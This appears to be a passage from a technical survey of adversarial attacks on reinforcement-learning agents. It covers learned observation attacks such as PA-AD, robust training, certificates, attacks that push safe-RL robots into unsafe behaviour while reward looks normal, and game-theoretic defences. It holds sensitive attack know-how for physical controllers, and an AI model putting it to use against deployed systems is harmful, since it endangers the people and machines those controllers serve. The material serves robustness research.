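*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker that falsifies nothing and simply plays a game against a defender who uses Q-learning to protect a network of three connected assets. At each step, the attacker chooses an asset to attack and the defender chooses one to protect, though either can do nothing instead. The attacker knows the rules of the game and the defender's learning method, and it sees every move, so it can compute the defender's current Q-table and,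 from that, the probability of each move the defender might make next.

The attack state is the condition of the network together with the defender's 36-entry table. The attacker's moves affect what the defender learns, so an attack that gains little now may be worthwhile if it teaches the defender to protect the wrong asset. Arslantas and colleagues prove that a best stationary attack exists, and they approximate its value with a neural network.

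They also give an error bound for a method that samples tables and treats every other table like the nearest sample. With their discount factor of 0.95, the bound would be useful only if the samples were about a millionth of a unit apart in all 36 dimensions, so the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

The planning attacker earned more than a greedy attacker who also knew the defender's table but maximised only the immediate reward. A larger value network did better than a simple linear one, so the results may understate what the best attack could achieve. When the defender explored more, the planning attacker's advantage over one who used only Q-learning shrank. Its total reward still rose, presumably because a defender that moves more randomly leaves the valuable assets unprotected more often.

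## 2021 to 2026: learned attacks on neural-network policies and training against them

Russo and Proutiere trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in 2019, mostly on small control tasks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to larger simulated robots, then used the learned attacker to train more robust victims. Some of these researchers had defined the optimal attacker a year earlier but had not computed it for a neural network.

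### A second network as the attacker

The attacker is a neural network of its own, and it learns from steps like this one:

1. The network receives the true state s and outputs a list of changes Δ, one for each coordinate.
2. A clipping step brings s + Δ into the perturbation set B(s), so that no coordinate is off by more than ε.
3. The victim acts on the clipped reading, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
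4. The attacker records −r as its own reward. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the network to make the more damaging changes more likely.

This procedure treats the victim as part of the attack MDP. The attacker has to run the victim and see the states and rewards, but never uses the victim's weights or gradients.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned attack lowered the victim's reward from 5,687 to −872, while the best earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, lowered it to 268. On HalfCheetah, the learned attack lowered reward from 7,117 to −660, and Robust Sarsa lowered it to 489. Both robots earn reward by moving forward. Robust Sarsa made them stop, while the learned attack made them move backward. Some of the difference in scores may arise because each Robust Sarsa score is the lowest from 30 trained value functions, while each learned-attack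 score is the lowest from 100 to 200 trained attackers.

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they name this attack. A network may be unable to represent the optimal policy of the attack MDP, and training may stop well short of it. An optimal attack would do at least as much damage as any other with the same ε, but in their tables Robust Sarsa left a lower score than the learned attack on 5 of the 28 victims, so the learned attack was not optimal in those cases.

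Policies without neural networks can also be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues also computed the exact attack on a small grid, against a victim whose policy is an optimal table. The attacker makes the victim walk into a trap repeatedly by showing it neighbouring cells instead of its own. The track robot's policy is likewise a correct table, with two entries, and the robot still loses 8.8 of its 10.

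### A director and an actor for images

The direct method has trouble with images. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, and the attacker's network outputs a change to each. An Atari policy takes 28,224 pixel values as input, and the attacker would have to learn by trial and error which combinations of changes matter. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, trained such an attacker against a DQN agent on Pong, and the agent's score fell from 21 to 20.

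Their alternative starts from what an observation attack does to behaviour. If h(s) is the reading the attacker shows in state s, the victim acts exactly as if it had a different policy:

π_h(a | s) = π(a | h(s))

Readings that have the same effect on the victim's behaviour are equally useful to the attacker, as Russo and Proutiere had found for deterministic victims. The attacker can therefore plan in terms of action probabilities, of which an Atari game has at most 18, and use a separate search to find pixels that produce them.

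The attacker can also ignore most of the probabilities it could produce. Suppose a randomised version of the track robot turns with probability 10% on the track, and false readings can move that figure anywhere between 5% and 30%. Only 5% and 30% are worth considering. Sun and colleagues prove this in general. Let 𝓑 be the set of all policies π_h that the attacker can produce within its budget. Then 𝓑 contains a best policy for the attacker, π′, on its outermost boundary, which means that for every state s and every θ > 0, no policy in 𝓑 takes the value

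π′(· | s) + θ [π′(· | s) − π(· | s)]

in state s. In words, some best attack pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in whatever direction it pushes them.

The proof compares policies that differ in only one state. If a best attack stops short of the boundary in state s, its probabilities there lie on a line between the victim's probabilities and others further out. Along this line, the victim's value either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same. The value at the victim's end cannot be lower than under the best attack, so the value at the far end cannot be higher. The attacker therefore does at least as well by moving to the far end.

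Read literally, the definition excludes every attack that leaves some state unchanged, because a difference of zero stays zero whatever θ is. For example, it excludes the planner that leaves the robot's reading at the gate unchanged. The theorem needs an exception for unchanged states.

The attack, called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), splits the work accordingly. The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning that takes the true state as input and outputs a direction d in which to push the victim's action probabilities. The actor is a gradient search that needs no training. It searches B(s) for the reading ŝ that moves those probabilities furthest along d. The victim acts on ŝ, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward. If the victim is deterministic, the director chooses an action and the actor searches for an image that triggers it. For continuous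 controls, the actor searches for the reading that brings the victim's action closest to the one the director chose.

The attack is white-box because the actor needs the victim's gradients. Its best solution is in principle an optimal attack, but in practice the actor solves its problem only approximately, and the director may not learn the best directions.

The table shows average scores of DQN agents on five Atari games. "One-step" is the lowest score from any of the earlier gradient attacks.

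| Game | ε | No attack | One-step | Direct learned attack | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

PA-AD left the agent with the lowest score in all 13 Atari comparisons that Sun and colleagues report, although its lead on Seaquest is negligible. The direct attack did worse than the one-step attacks because it hardly learned anything. In Pong, a perturbation about a twentieth of the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image produced a score of −21, the worst possible.

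On the simulated robots, whose observations are much smaller, the two learned attacks are closer.

| Robot | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Direct learned attack | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The direct attack still did more damage on HalfCheetah. The largest gap is on Ant, which has the most coordinates to perturb.

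The direct attack can also fail in small problems. On MountainCar, which has only two state variables, it lowered a DQN agent's score to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained direct attackers with 216 combinations of settings. Only one brought the victim's score below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its undisturbed level. A developer who trained one direct attacker with plausible settings would probably have concluded that the victim was robust. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the settings brought the score below 2,000.

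### Training victim and attacker in turn

Zhang and colleagues use their learned attacker in a training method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The victim and the attacker take turns training, one round each with the victim first, against the latest version of the other. Some victims have an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations, which can in theory help against an attacker. Some also have a smoothness penalty, which discourages large changes in action when the observation changes only slightly.

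The table gives the undisturbed score and the lowest score under six kinds of attack.

| Victim | Ant, no attack | Ant, best attack | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Alternating training | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
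| Alternating training, memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Alternating training, memory, smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did not make the victims robust. On Ant, the smoothness penalty made by far the largest difference, and a victim given alternating training without it could barely move forward under attack. On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone protected the victim but halved its score without an attack, and the full combination avoided most of that loss. The experiments did not include a victim with memory and the smoothness penalty but no attacker in training, so they cannot show how much alternating training adds to the other two.

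Training against a weak attacker may make an agent more vulnerable to a stronger one. In Hopper, victims trained against the older gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues earned a reward of only 291 under the learned attack, compared with 636 for a standard victim.

Alternating training took 5 million steps instead of 2 million for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Results vary so much between runs that Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims for each configuration and reported the one with median robustness. Evaluation takes even more computation. Sun and colleagues separately measured a training time of 4.88 hours for one direct attacker on Ant, so a search over 100 of them would take almost 490 hours on the same graphics card.

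Sun and colleagues replaced the direct attacker in alternating training with PA-AD, which learns faster. After half the usual number of training steps on Ant, a victim trained with PA-AD had a lowest score of 2,403 under the attacks they tried, compared with −18 for one trained with the direct attacker. Worst-case-aware training, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mention in *CIVA*, reduces training further because it needs no explicit runs against an attacker.

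### Upper bounds and certificates

A victim's score under a learned attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case score, so a stronger attack may produce a lower one. Sun and colleagues soon tested this by attacking the four most robust victims from 2021 with PA-AD, using the same ε. They then trained new victims against PA-AD.

| Robot | 2021 victim, best attack in 2021 | 2021 victim under PA-AD | Victim trained against PA-AD, lowest score |
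|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 2,986 |

The Ant victim kept at most 4% of its undisturbed score, not the 70% it had seemed to keep. Ant's score of 3,765 came from the learned attack, but HalfCheetah's 4,806 came from Robust Sarsa, because the learned attack had lowered the score only to 5,058. Robust Sarsa's stronger result on HalfCheetah already suggested that the search for a learned attack had not found the worst case.

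The scores in the last column are also upper bounds on what the victims would score under an optimal attack. On Hopper, the victim trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the direct attack. Alternating training teaches a victim to handle the kinds of attacker it is trained against, which for this victim was only PA-AD.

These bounds are also estimates. The 2,576 for HalfCheetah is an average over 50 runs with a standard deviation of 1,548, which gives a standard error of about 220. Picking the lowest average from hundreds of attackers favours those that had lucky runs, unless the researchers retest the winner on new runs.

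A guarantee needs a bound from below:

certified bound ≤ return under the best attack ≤ return under any attack tried

For the track robot, the myopic attack gives an upper bound of 10 on the worst case, and the planned attack gives its exact value, 1.2. The smoothness bounds guarantee only that it is at least 0.

A certificate can be more precise for a network with discrete actions. If each input changes by at most ε, a weighted sum of the inputs stays within a fixed interval, and a program can propagate such intervals through the whole network. If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no reading in B(s) can change the victim's choice in that state.

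For DQN agents trained with a smoothness penalty, Sun and colleagues report that certificates at ε = 1/255 covered every tested state in Pong and Freeway, more than 98% in BankHeist and more than 47% in RoadRunner. If certificates cover every state the victim can reach, the attacker cannot change any of its actions, so the return is certain to stay the same. A rate of 98% does not guarantee this, because a wrong action in one of the remaining states may lead to a much worse state, as the track robot's first turn does. PA-AD did not lower the score in BankHeist. In RoadRunner, it reduced the score from 46,440 to 38,652, so the victim kept 83% of its score even though about half of the tested states had no certificate. A state may lack a certificate simply because the intervals are too wide to prove that the victim's action cannot change.

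These agents played simplified games, with a single frame as input and at most six actions. Such guarantees are harder to obtain with more inputs and actions.

### How damage grows with ε

An attacker with a larger ε can still show every reading allowed at a smaller one, so the damage from the best attack never falls as ε grows. How quickly the damage rises depends on the victim. The table shows BankHeist scores under PA-AD for victims trained with the A2C algorithm.

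| Victim | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| Alternating training with PA-AD | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

The standard victim lost 792 points at the smaller budget and another 152 when the budget tripled. Both robust victims started with lower scores and lost points more gradually.

Scores can also drop suddenly as ε grows. RADIAL-DQN, an agent trained with interval bounds, scored 39,102 on RoadRunner without an attack and 38,214 under PA-AD at ε = 1/255. At 3/255, it scored 1,366 under PA-AD and 9,808 under the best other attack. An agent that always takes its top-rated action doesn't change its choice until some reading in B(s) makes it rate another action highest, so its losses come in jumps. A test at one ε is therefore little guide to performance at an ε three times as large, and researchers should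 report the full curve of score against ε.

### Victims with a safety limit

In safe reinforcement learning, the victim receives a cost for dangerous behaviour as well as a reward for its task. It maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold κ. This problem is a constrained MDP, as is the problem of an attacker with an expected budget. An attacker in this setting may care more about the victim's cost than its reward.

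*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two such goals. One attacker shows the victim the reading that leads it to the action with the highest Q-value for cost, and the other does the same for reward. If the victim already follows the best policy that respects the cost limit, any behaviour that earns more reward must break that limit. An attacker who raises such a victim's reward therefore always makes it unsafe, and an operator who watches only the reward will see nothing wrong.

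The table shows reward and cost per episode. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for speed and incur costs for exceeding a speed limit or leaving a corridor. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for driving in a circle that extends beyond a safe zone.

| Task | No attack | Attack that raises cost | Attack that raises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
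| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |

On Car-Run, both attackers made the car drive too fast, which raised both reward and cost. An attack designed only to change the victim's actions as much as possible raised cost much less, since a robot that performs badly may stay away from danger.

Neither attacker is optimal for its own goal. On Ant-Run and Car-Circle, the reward-seeking attacker caused about twice as much cost as the cost-seeking one, and in both Circle tasks it lowered the reward. This is probably because both attackers use Q-values that assume no further interference, a weakness they share with the lowest-Q attack. A planned attack on cost should do at least as well as the better of the two, so the true worst case may be well above these figures.

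Liu and colleagues also bound the expected discounted cost from above. Let L measure how fast the victim's action probabilities change with the observation, C the largest cost in one step, and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. For a victim that respects its limit κ without an attack, the cost under any attack is at most

κ + 2LεC [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

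With γ = 0.9, C = 1, p = 1 and Lε = 0.01, the attack can add at most 2.72. Lobel and Parr's formula, applied to costs instead of rewards, gives 0.92 for the same case.

The more recent *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* measured the victim's total reward and total cost at several budgets. Its attacker learns a danger score, a model of the dynamics and a substitute policy from 20 recorded safe runs and its own practice, then searches for perturbations that should lead to a more dangerous next state. On DroneRun, the victim's reward was 1,137 without an attack. Under attack, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.20 raised the reward from 829 to 964 and the cost from 9 to 256. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the reward fell only from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 at the largest budget, while the cost rose from 0.01 to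 11.93.

On DroneCircle, a larger budget eventually lowered the total cost, from an average of 54.8 per episode at ε = 0.05 to 43.2 at ε = 0.10. The total fell because more episodes ended early, and a drone that is no longer flying incurs no more costs. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, while the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264. The attacker was maximising danger at the next step rather than total cost. The best attack on total cost could not have weakened with a larger budget, because it could have reused the smaller perturbations and kept the drone in the air.

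In a test with a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, the researchers avoided this problem by counting as a violation every step lost after the robot left the track. Their attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs at ε = 0.1, while random perturbations of the same size did so in none of five runs. The attacker altered the robot software's encoding of the camera image, so it would need access to that software.

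The two studies of safe victims disagree about which defence works better. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, training against their attackers worked best. On Car-Circle, a victim trained against the cost attack had costs of 1.4 and 9.0 under the two attacks, though its undisturbed reward was 270 instead of 447. Victims with smoothness penalties had costs between 84 and 126. In the later study, a victim trained against the cost attack had a cost of 65 on the same task, and one with a smoothness penalty had a cost of 0.8. The later study used a different attack and set ε = 0.10 on Car-Circle, twice the value in the earlier training and tests. Since victims with a smoothness penalty had done badly against a smaller but more direct attack, the cost of 0.8 is weak evidence that such a victim is safe.

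### Choosing which coordinates to disturb

An attacker can also choose how to distribute its budget within an observation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot drifted a little but still arrived when the attacker spread its perturbation evenly over all sensor readings. Concentrating the same budget on readings from the front made the robot run into hazards and never reach the goal.

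Leaving some coordinates unchanged lets the attacker change others more if the budget ε limits the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length, but not if ε limits each coordinate separately. With 100 coordinates and an overall length of 10, the attacker can move every coordinate by 1 or just four coordinates by 5 each.

The STAR attack learns a mask that reduces the perturbation on coordinates that matter little. It also rewards perturbations that spread the victim's visits over many states, because some of these states may be especially vulnerable. This reward resembles the lure on the track.

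### Victims with a world model

A world-model agent acts on a latent state, an internal summary of what it has seen so far, which it updates with each new image using learned dynamics. Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3, a well-known world-model agent, and found that perturbations computed separately for each frame had little lasting effect because the latent state averages them out.

Their attack therefore reuses the same few patterns throughout an episode. Before the attack, they compute 600 perturbations that lower the victim's own estimate of its value. They then use singular value decomposition to extract the 32 patterns that account for most of the variation among these perturbations. During the episode, the attacker adjusts only the strengths of the 32 patterns instead of 12,288 pixel values. Each update takes a weighted average of the previous strengths (three quarters) and the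 newly computed ones (one quarter), so the perturbation changes slowly.

With ε = 24/255, this attack lowered the score on a walking task from 952 to 704, and on Pong from 21 to 3. The choice of patterns mattered, since 32 random patterns lowered the walking score only to 887, and an unrestricted search over all pixels lowered it only to 832. Without smoothing over time, the attack lowered the walking score slightly further, to 697, but flickered more.

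Under PA-AD, DreamerV3 still scored 17 on Pong, whereas a DQN agent had scored −21 with an ε about 470 times smaller. This suggests that a latent state protects the victim. However, each attack had only five episodes and a few gradient steps per frame, and the two agents differ in many other ways.

The attack by Wang and colleagues also has the flaw of the 2020 lowest-V attack, since an image that lowers the victim's value estimate need not make the victim choose a bad action. An attacker that plans ahead would instead target the victim's later rewards, and its attack MDP would have to include DreamerV3's latent state. Until someone trains an attacker on that larger problem, the returns of 704 and 3 are only upper bounds on DreamerV3's worst-case return.

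## 2020 to 2025: the victim's best reply to an optimal attacker

Training against one attacker teaches a victim to withstand that attacker, but a better one may still defeat it. The victim therefore needs the policy that keeps the most reward against whichever attack is worst for it. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always best in every state. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues showed that if an attacker can alter what a victim without memory observes, the victim may have to randomise and may have no policy that is best in every state.

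### Three states and no best policy

Their example has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, stay and move. Moving takes the victim from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The victim earns 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The printed list of transitions differs slightly, but the paper's values fit these rules.) The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other to the victim.

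If the victim always stays when it sees one reading and always moves when it sees another, the attacker can trigger either action anywhere and reduce the return to 0. Six of the eight deterministic policies have this weakness, including the one that is best without an attacker. The other two ignore the reading.

| Policy | Return from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
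| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues computed the first four rows, and the last follows from the same rules. No deterministic policy does as well as the coin in every state, since always staying earns nothing from S1 and always moving earns less than the coin from every state. The coin ignores the reading, so the attacker cannot interfere with it, but it picks the right action only half the time in every state. A victim that moves one time in ten does better than the fair coin from all three states.

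No policy is best from every starting state. To earn a return of 100 from S2, the victim must stay at every step, whatever the attacker shows it. The attacker may show "S1", so the victim must also stay whenever it reads "S1". If it then starts in S1, it never leaves and earns 0, which is less than the coin earns there.

### How memory helps

Suppose the attacker follows a fixed rule, showing the victim reading o in state s with probability ν(o | s). The victim then faces a partially observable MDP, because its sensor errs with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2021. It holds only while ν stays the same, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adjusts to the victim's policy.

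In a partially observable MDP, a single reading may fit several states, so earlier readings and actions carry useful information. The victim can summarise them in a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After taking action a and receiving reading o, it updates the belief to

b′(s′) ∝ ν(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the previous states s. The sum predicts where the victim should now be, and the factor ν(o | s′) corrects the prediction according to how often the attacker shows o in s′.

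The track robot knows that it starts on the track, so it assigns probability 1 to the track and 0 to the ledge, and driving forward doesn't change these probabilities. No reading can raise a probability of 0, so the robot ignores a reading of "ledge", keeps driving forward and earns 10 instead of 1.2. It doesn't need observations or any knowledge of ν, because it can work out its position from its starting point and its actions. If a gust of wind could push it onto the ledge, it would need its sensor.

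The robot also depends on knowing where it started. Suppose it starts on the track or the ledge with equal probability, and the attacker always shows "track". Driving forward then earns 10 from one start and 0 from the other, an average of 5. Turning at every step is safe from both starts and earns 6 on average, which is the most the robot can guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues tested memory on the small grid from their 2021 paper, in which the exact attack repeatedly leads a victim with a perfect table into a trap. They held that attacker fixed and ran SARSOP, a solver for small partially observable MDPs, on the resulting problem. It produced a controller with eight memory states. Each memory state determines an action, and the next reading determines which memory state follows. With this controller, the victim reached its goal and received almost the full reward.

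The controller is a reply to one attacker, and another attacker who knew the controller could plan against it by including its memory state in the attack MDP. The experiment did not measure how much reward the victim would then receive. Solvers like SARSOP also cannot handle deep reinforcement learning environments, so the researchers gave their victims recurrent networks and used alternating training instead.

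### Memory without a known start

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues left open whether a victim with memory always has a policy that is best in every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues used the same three-state example to prove that it does not (*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, 2026).

Suppose some policy with full memory earned 100 from S2 and S3 and more than 0 from S1. If the victim starts in S1 and the attacker shows the true state, the victim sees "S1" repeatedly. To earn anything, it must have a positive probability of moving after some number n of these observations. If the victim instead starts in S3 and the attacker shows "S1" n times, the victim has the same record and therefore the same probability of moving. But moving in S3 gives up a reward, so the return from S3 is below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

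A victim that knows its starting state can ignore the readings and still earn 100. From S1 it moves once and then stays, and from S2 or S3 it always stays. If the three starts are equally likely and the victim doesn't know which one occurred, it can guarantee at most 66.7, by always staying. An attacker who always shows "S1" gives the victim no information, and the three states remain equally likely whatever the victim does. Staying then earns two thirds per step on average, and moving earns one third.

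The victim in this model also never sees its own rewards. If it did, and the attacker could not falsify them, it could infer from a reward of 0 after staying that it was in S1. It could then move once and stay, losing 1 out of 100. So the example exaggerates the difficulty for agents that can measure their own performance.

A best policy does exist once the starting probabilities are given. Han, Su and colleagues proved this in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) for memoryless policies in problems with finitely many states and actions, where the aim is the highest worst-case return averaged over the possible starts. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved it for policies with memory. For an unknown start, *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) proposes a compromise that compares a policy's return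 from each state with the best return possible for a victim that knows it starts there, and keeps the largest gap small. In the three-state example, the largest gap is 50 for the fair coin and about 39 for a policy that moves one time in ten.

### One decision process for all four channels

To defend a policy, the victim must first know the best attack against it, and the attacker may be able to manipulate more than observations. McMahan and colleagues therefore built the meta-MDP, an attack MDP that covers all four channels and gives the attacker one decision at each of the four moments in a time step.

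| Moment | The attacker sees | It chooses | Then chance determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state s | a state from B(s) | the observation o |
| 2 | s, o | an observation from B(s, o) | the victim's action a, by its policy |
| 3 | s, o, a | an action from B(s, o, a) | the reward r |
| 4 | s, o, a, r | a reward from B(s, o, a, r) | the next state |

The attacker's choice replaces the original value in the later rows. Each choice must come from a feasible set B, which may depend on everything that has happened so far in the same time step. A channel is closed if its feasible set contains only the true value. When only the observation channel is open, the meta-MDP reduces to the attack MDP of Russo and Proutiere and of Zhang and colleagues.

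The attacker receives its reward, g(s, a, r), only at the fourth moment. Since one step of the environment takes four steps of the meta-MDP, the discount factor per moment is γ^(1/4), or about 0.974 for γ = 0.9.

To minimise the victim's reward, McMahan and colleagues set g to −r, where r is the reward the victim receives after any falsification. An attacker with access to the fourth channel can therefore score well by writing zeros into the robot's log while the robot drives undisturbed. To measure real harm to a finished policy, an analyst should close that channel or define g by the true reward.

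The meta-MDP is only somewhat larger than the environment. The track robot has three states (counting "end"), three possible readings, two actions and three possible rewards, so the attacker faces at most 3 + 9 + 18 + 54 = 84 situations. In general, the meta-MDP's size is polynomial in that of the environment, provided that the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them. Standard planning methods therefore find the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

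In an environment with too many states to list, a planner can still succeed if the environment is a linear MDP with a limited number of features. The earlier attack MDP loses this property because its transition probabilities are products of the victim's policy π and the environment's P. With the four moments, each transition involves only π or only P. If both are linear, the meta-MDP is linear too, and it needs at most one more feature than whichever of them has more. The extra feature holds the attacker's reward. But the theorem requires the victim's policy to be linear in fixed features, which excludes neural-network policies in general.

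If the victim has a memory, the size of the meta-MDP also depends on the size of the victim's policy table, which has one row for every possible memory. A robot that remembers its last ten readings of "track" or "ledge" has 1,024 possible memories, and one that remembers its last twenty has more than a million.

An episode budget again requires adding the counter k to the state, because the feasible sets depend only on the current time step. With a limit of three perturbations per run, this increases the robot's 84 situations to at most 336.

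### A victim that commits first

Once the victim's policy is in use, an attacker can study it and compute the best attack. McMahan and colleagues therefore treat the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The victim leads, and it looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V(π, ν)

where BR(π) contains the attacks that serve the attacker best against π, and V(π, ν) is the victim's return. The minimum matters when several attacks suit the attacker equally well, because the victim then has to prepare for the one that hurts it most. An attacker who wants the robot to end up in a particular place, for example, may not care how much reward it loses on the way.

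McMahan and colleagues also warn against preparing for an announced attack algorithm, because the attacker might announce one falsely to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker.

The victim loses nothing by committing first if the attacker's gain is exactly the victim's loss and both sides can randomise and remember. For this case, with given starting probabilities, Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the best policies to commit to are the same as the victim's policies in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

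McMahan and colleagues write the defence as a game by adding a fifth moment to the meta-MDP, at which the victim chooses its action, and changing the discount to γ^(1/5) per moment. The attacker sees everything, while the victim sees only what the attacker lets through. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) had already defined the equilibrium for games with this imbalance, in which the leader knows only how likely each situation is and the follower knows which one has occurred.

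### Why altered observations make the defence hard

If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, even when neither side has memory. McMahan and colleagues prove this using an attacker that has no choices to make.

Suppose several corridors in a building look the same to a robot, and let o(s) be what the robot sees at position s. If B(s) contains only o(s), the attacker has to show o(s) at every step, so the best defence is the best policy for a robot that cannot tell the corridors apart. Finding a good memoryless policy for such problems is known to be NP-hard, so the defence problem is NP-hard too.

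The difficulty therefore comes from the victim's poor view of its situation and would remain even if the attacker had no intelligence. The proof forbids the attacker to show the true state, which most perturbation sets include. Allowing it changes nothing if the false readings are symbols that no true state uses, because the victim can respond to each true reading as it would to the corresponding false one. Being shown the true state then neither helps nor hurts the victim.

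NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and small games can still be solved. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that computes approximate equilibria for this problem when both sides have memory. They split each time step into two half-steps, each with a discount factor of √γ. The attacker picks the reading in one half-step and the victim acts in the other, each waiting while the other moves. This turns the problem into a kind of game for which a solver already existed. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the victim's return and narrows the gap until it is below a chosen tolerance.

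The researchers tried it on 12 decisions in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. With the usual start, the victim, like the track robot, could play optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, so no observation attack could hurt it. The attack had an effect only when the researchers chose the start randomly from two similar positions that the attacker could make look alike.

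| Freeway | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Attacker, both sides without memory | 0.759 |

Memory recovered more than half of the loss, although the figure for players without memory is only approximate. The victim doesn't always benefit when both sides have memory. In a two-step game solved by hand, the victim's return was 0.25 if neither side had memory and 0 if both did, because the attacker could then choose its false reading based on the victim's first action.

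On randomly generated games, adding two steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a game of ten steps with four actions took about 37 minutes on one processor core. Freeway took two seconds only because many of its situations are equivalent.

### When the victim sees the true state

If the attacker can change states, actions or rewards but not observations, and the environment is fully observable, the victim knows the true state whenever it acts, and the two sides take turns with nothing hidden. McMahan and colleagues prove that the victim can compute a best stationary defence in polynomial time against an attacker who only wants to minimise the victim's return. For runs of limited length, they give a polynomial-time method against attackers with any goal. Both results again assume that rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker cannot change them.

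The method for limited runs is backward induction, which solves the last step first and works towards the beginning. Consider an attacker who changes actions. Let Vₙ(s) be the victim's return with n steps left, and let V₀ be 0. For an attacker who minimises this return,

Vₙ(s) = max over a of min over a′ in B(s, a) of [R(s, a′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a′) Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

The victim issues command a and the attacker turns it into a′. The victim gains nothing by randomising, because the attacker sees the command before choosing a′.

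Suppose the track robot has a third command, "crawl", which earns 0.5 on the track and 0 on the ledge and leaves the robot where it is. The attacker can swap "forward" and "turn" but cannot change "crawl". Once on the ledge, the robot can earn nothing more, because the attacker can turn any attempt to return into a fall. The calculation for the track, with γ = 0.9, is as follows.

| Steps left | Wheels go forward | Wheels turn | Robot crawls | Robot's best command | Value |
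|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | forward | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | crawl | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 1.2 | 1.76 | crawl | 1.76 |

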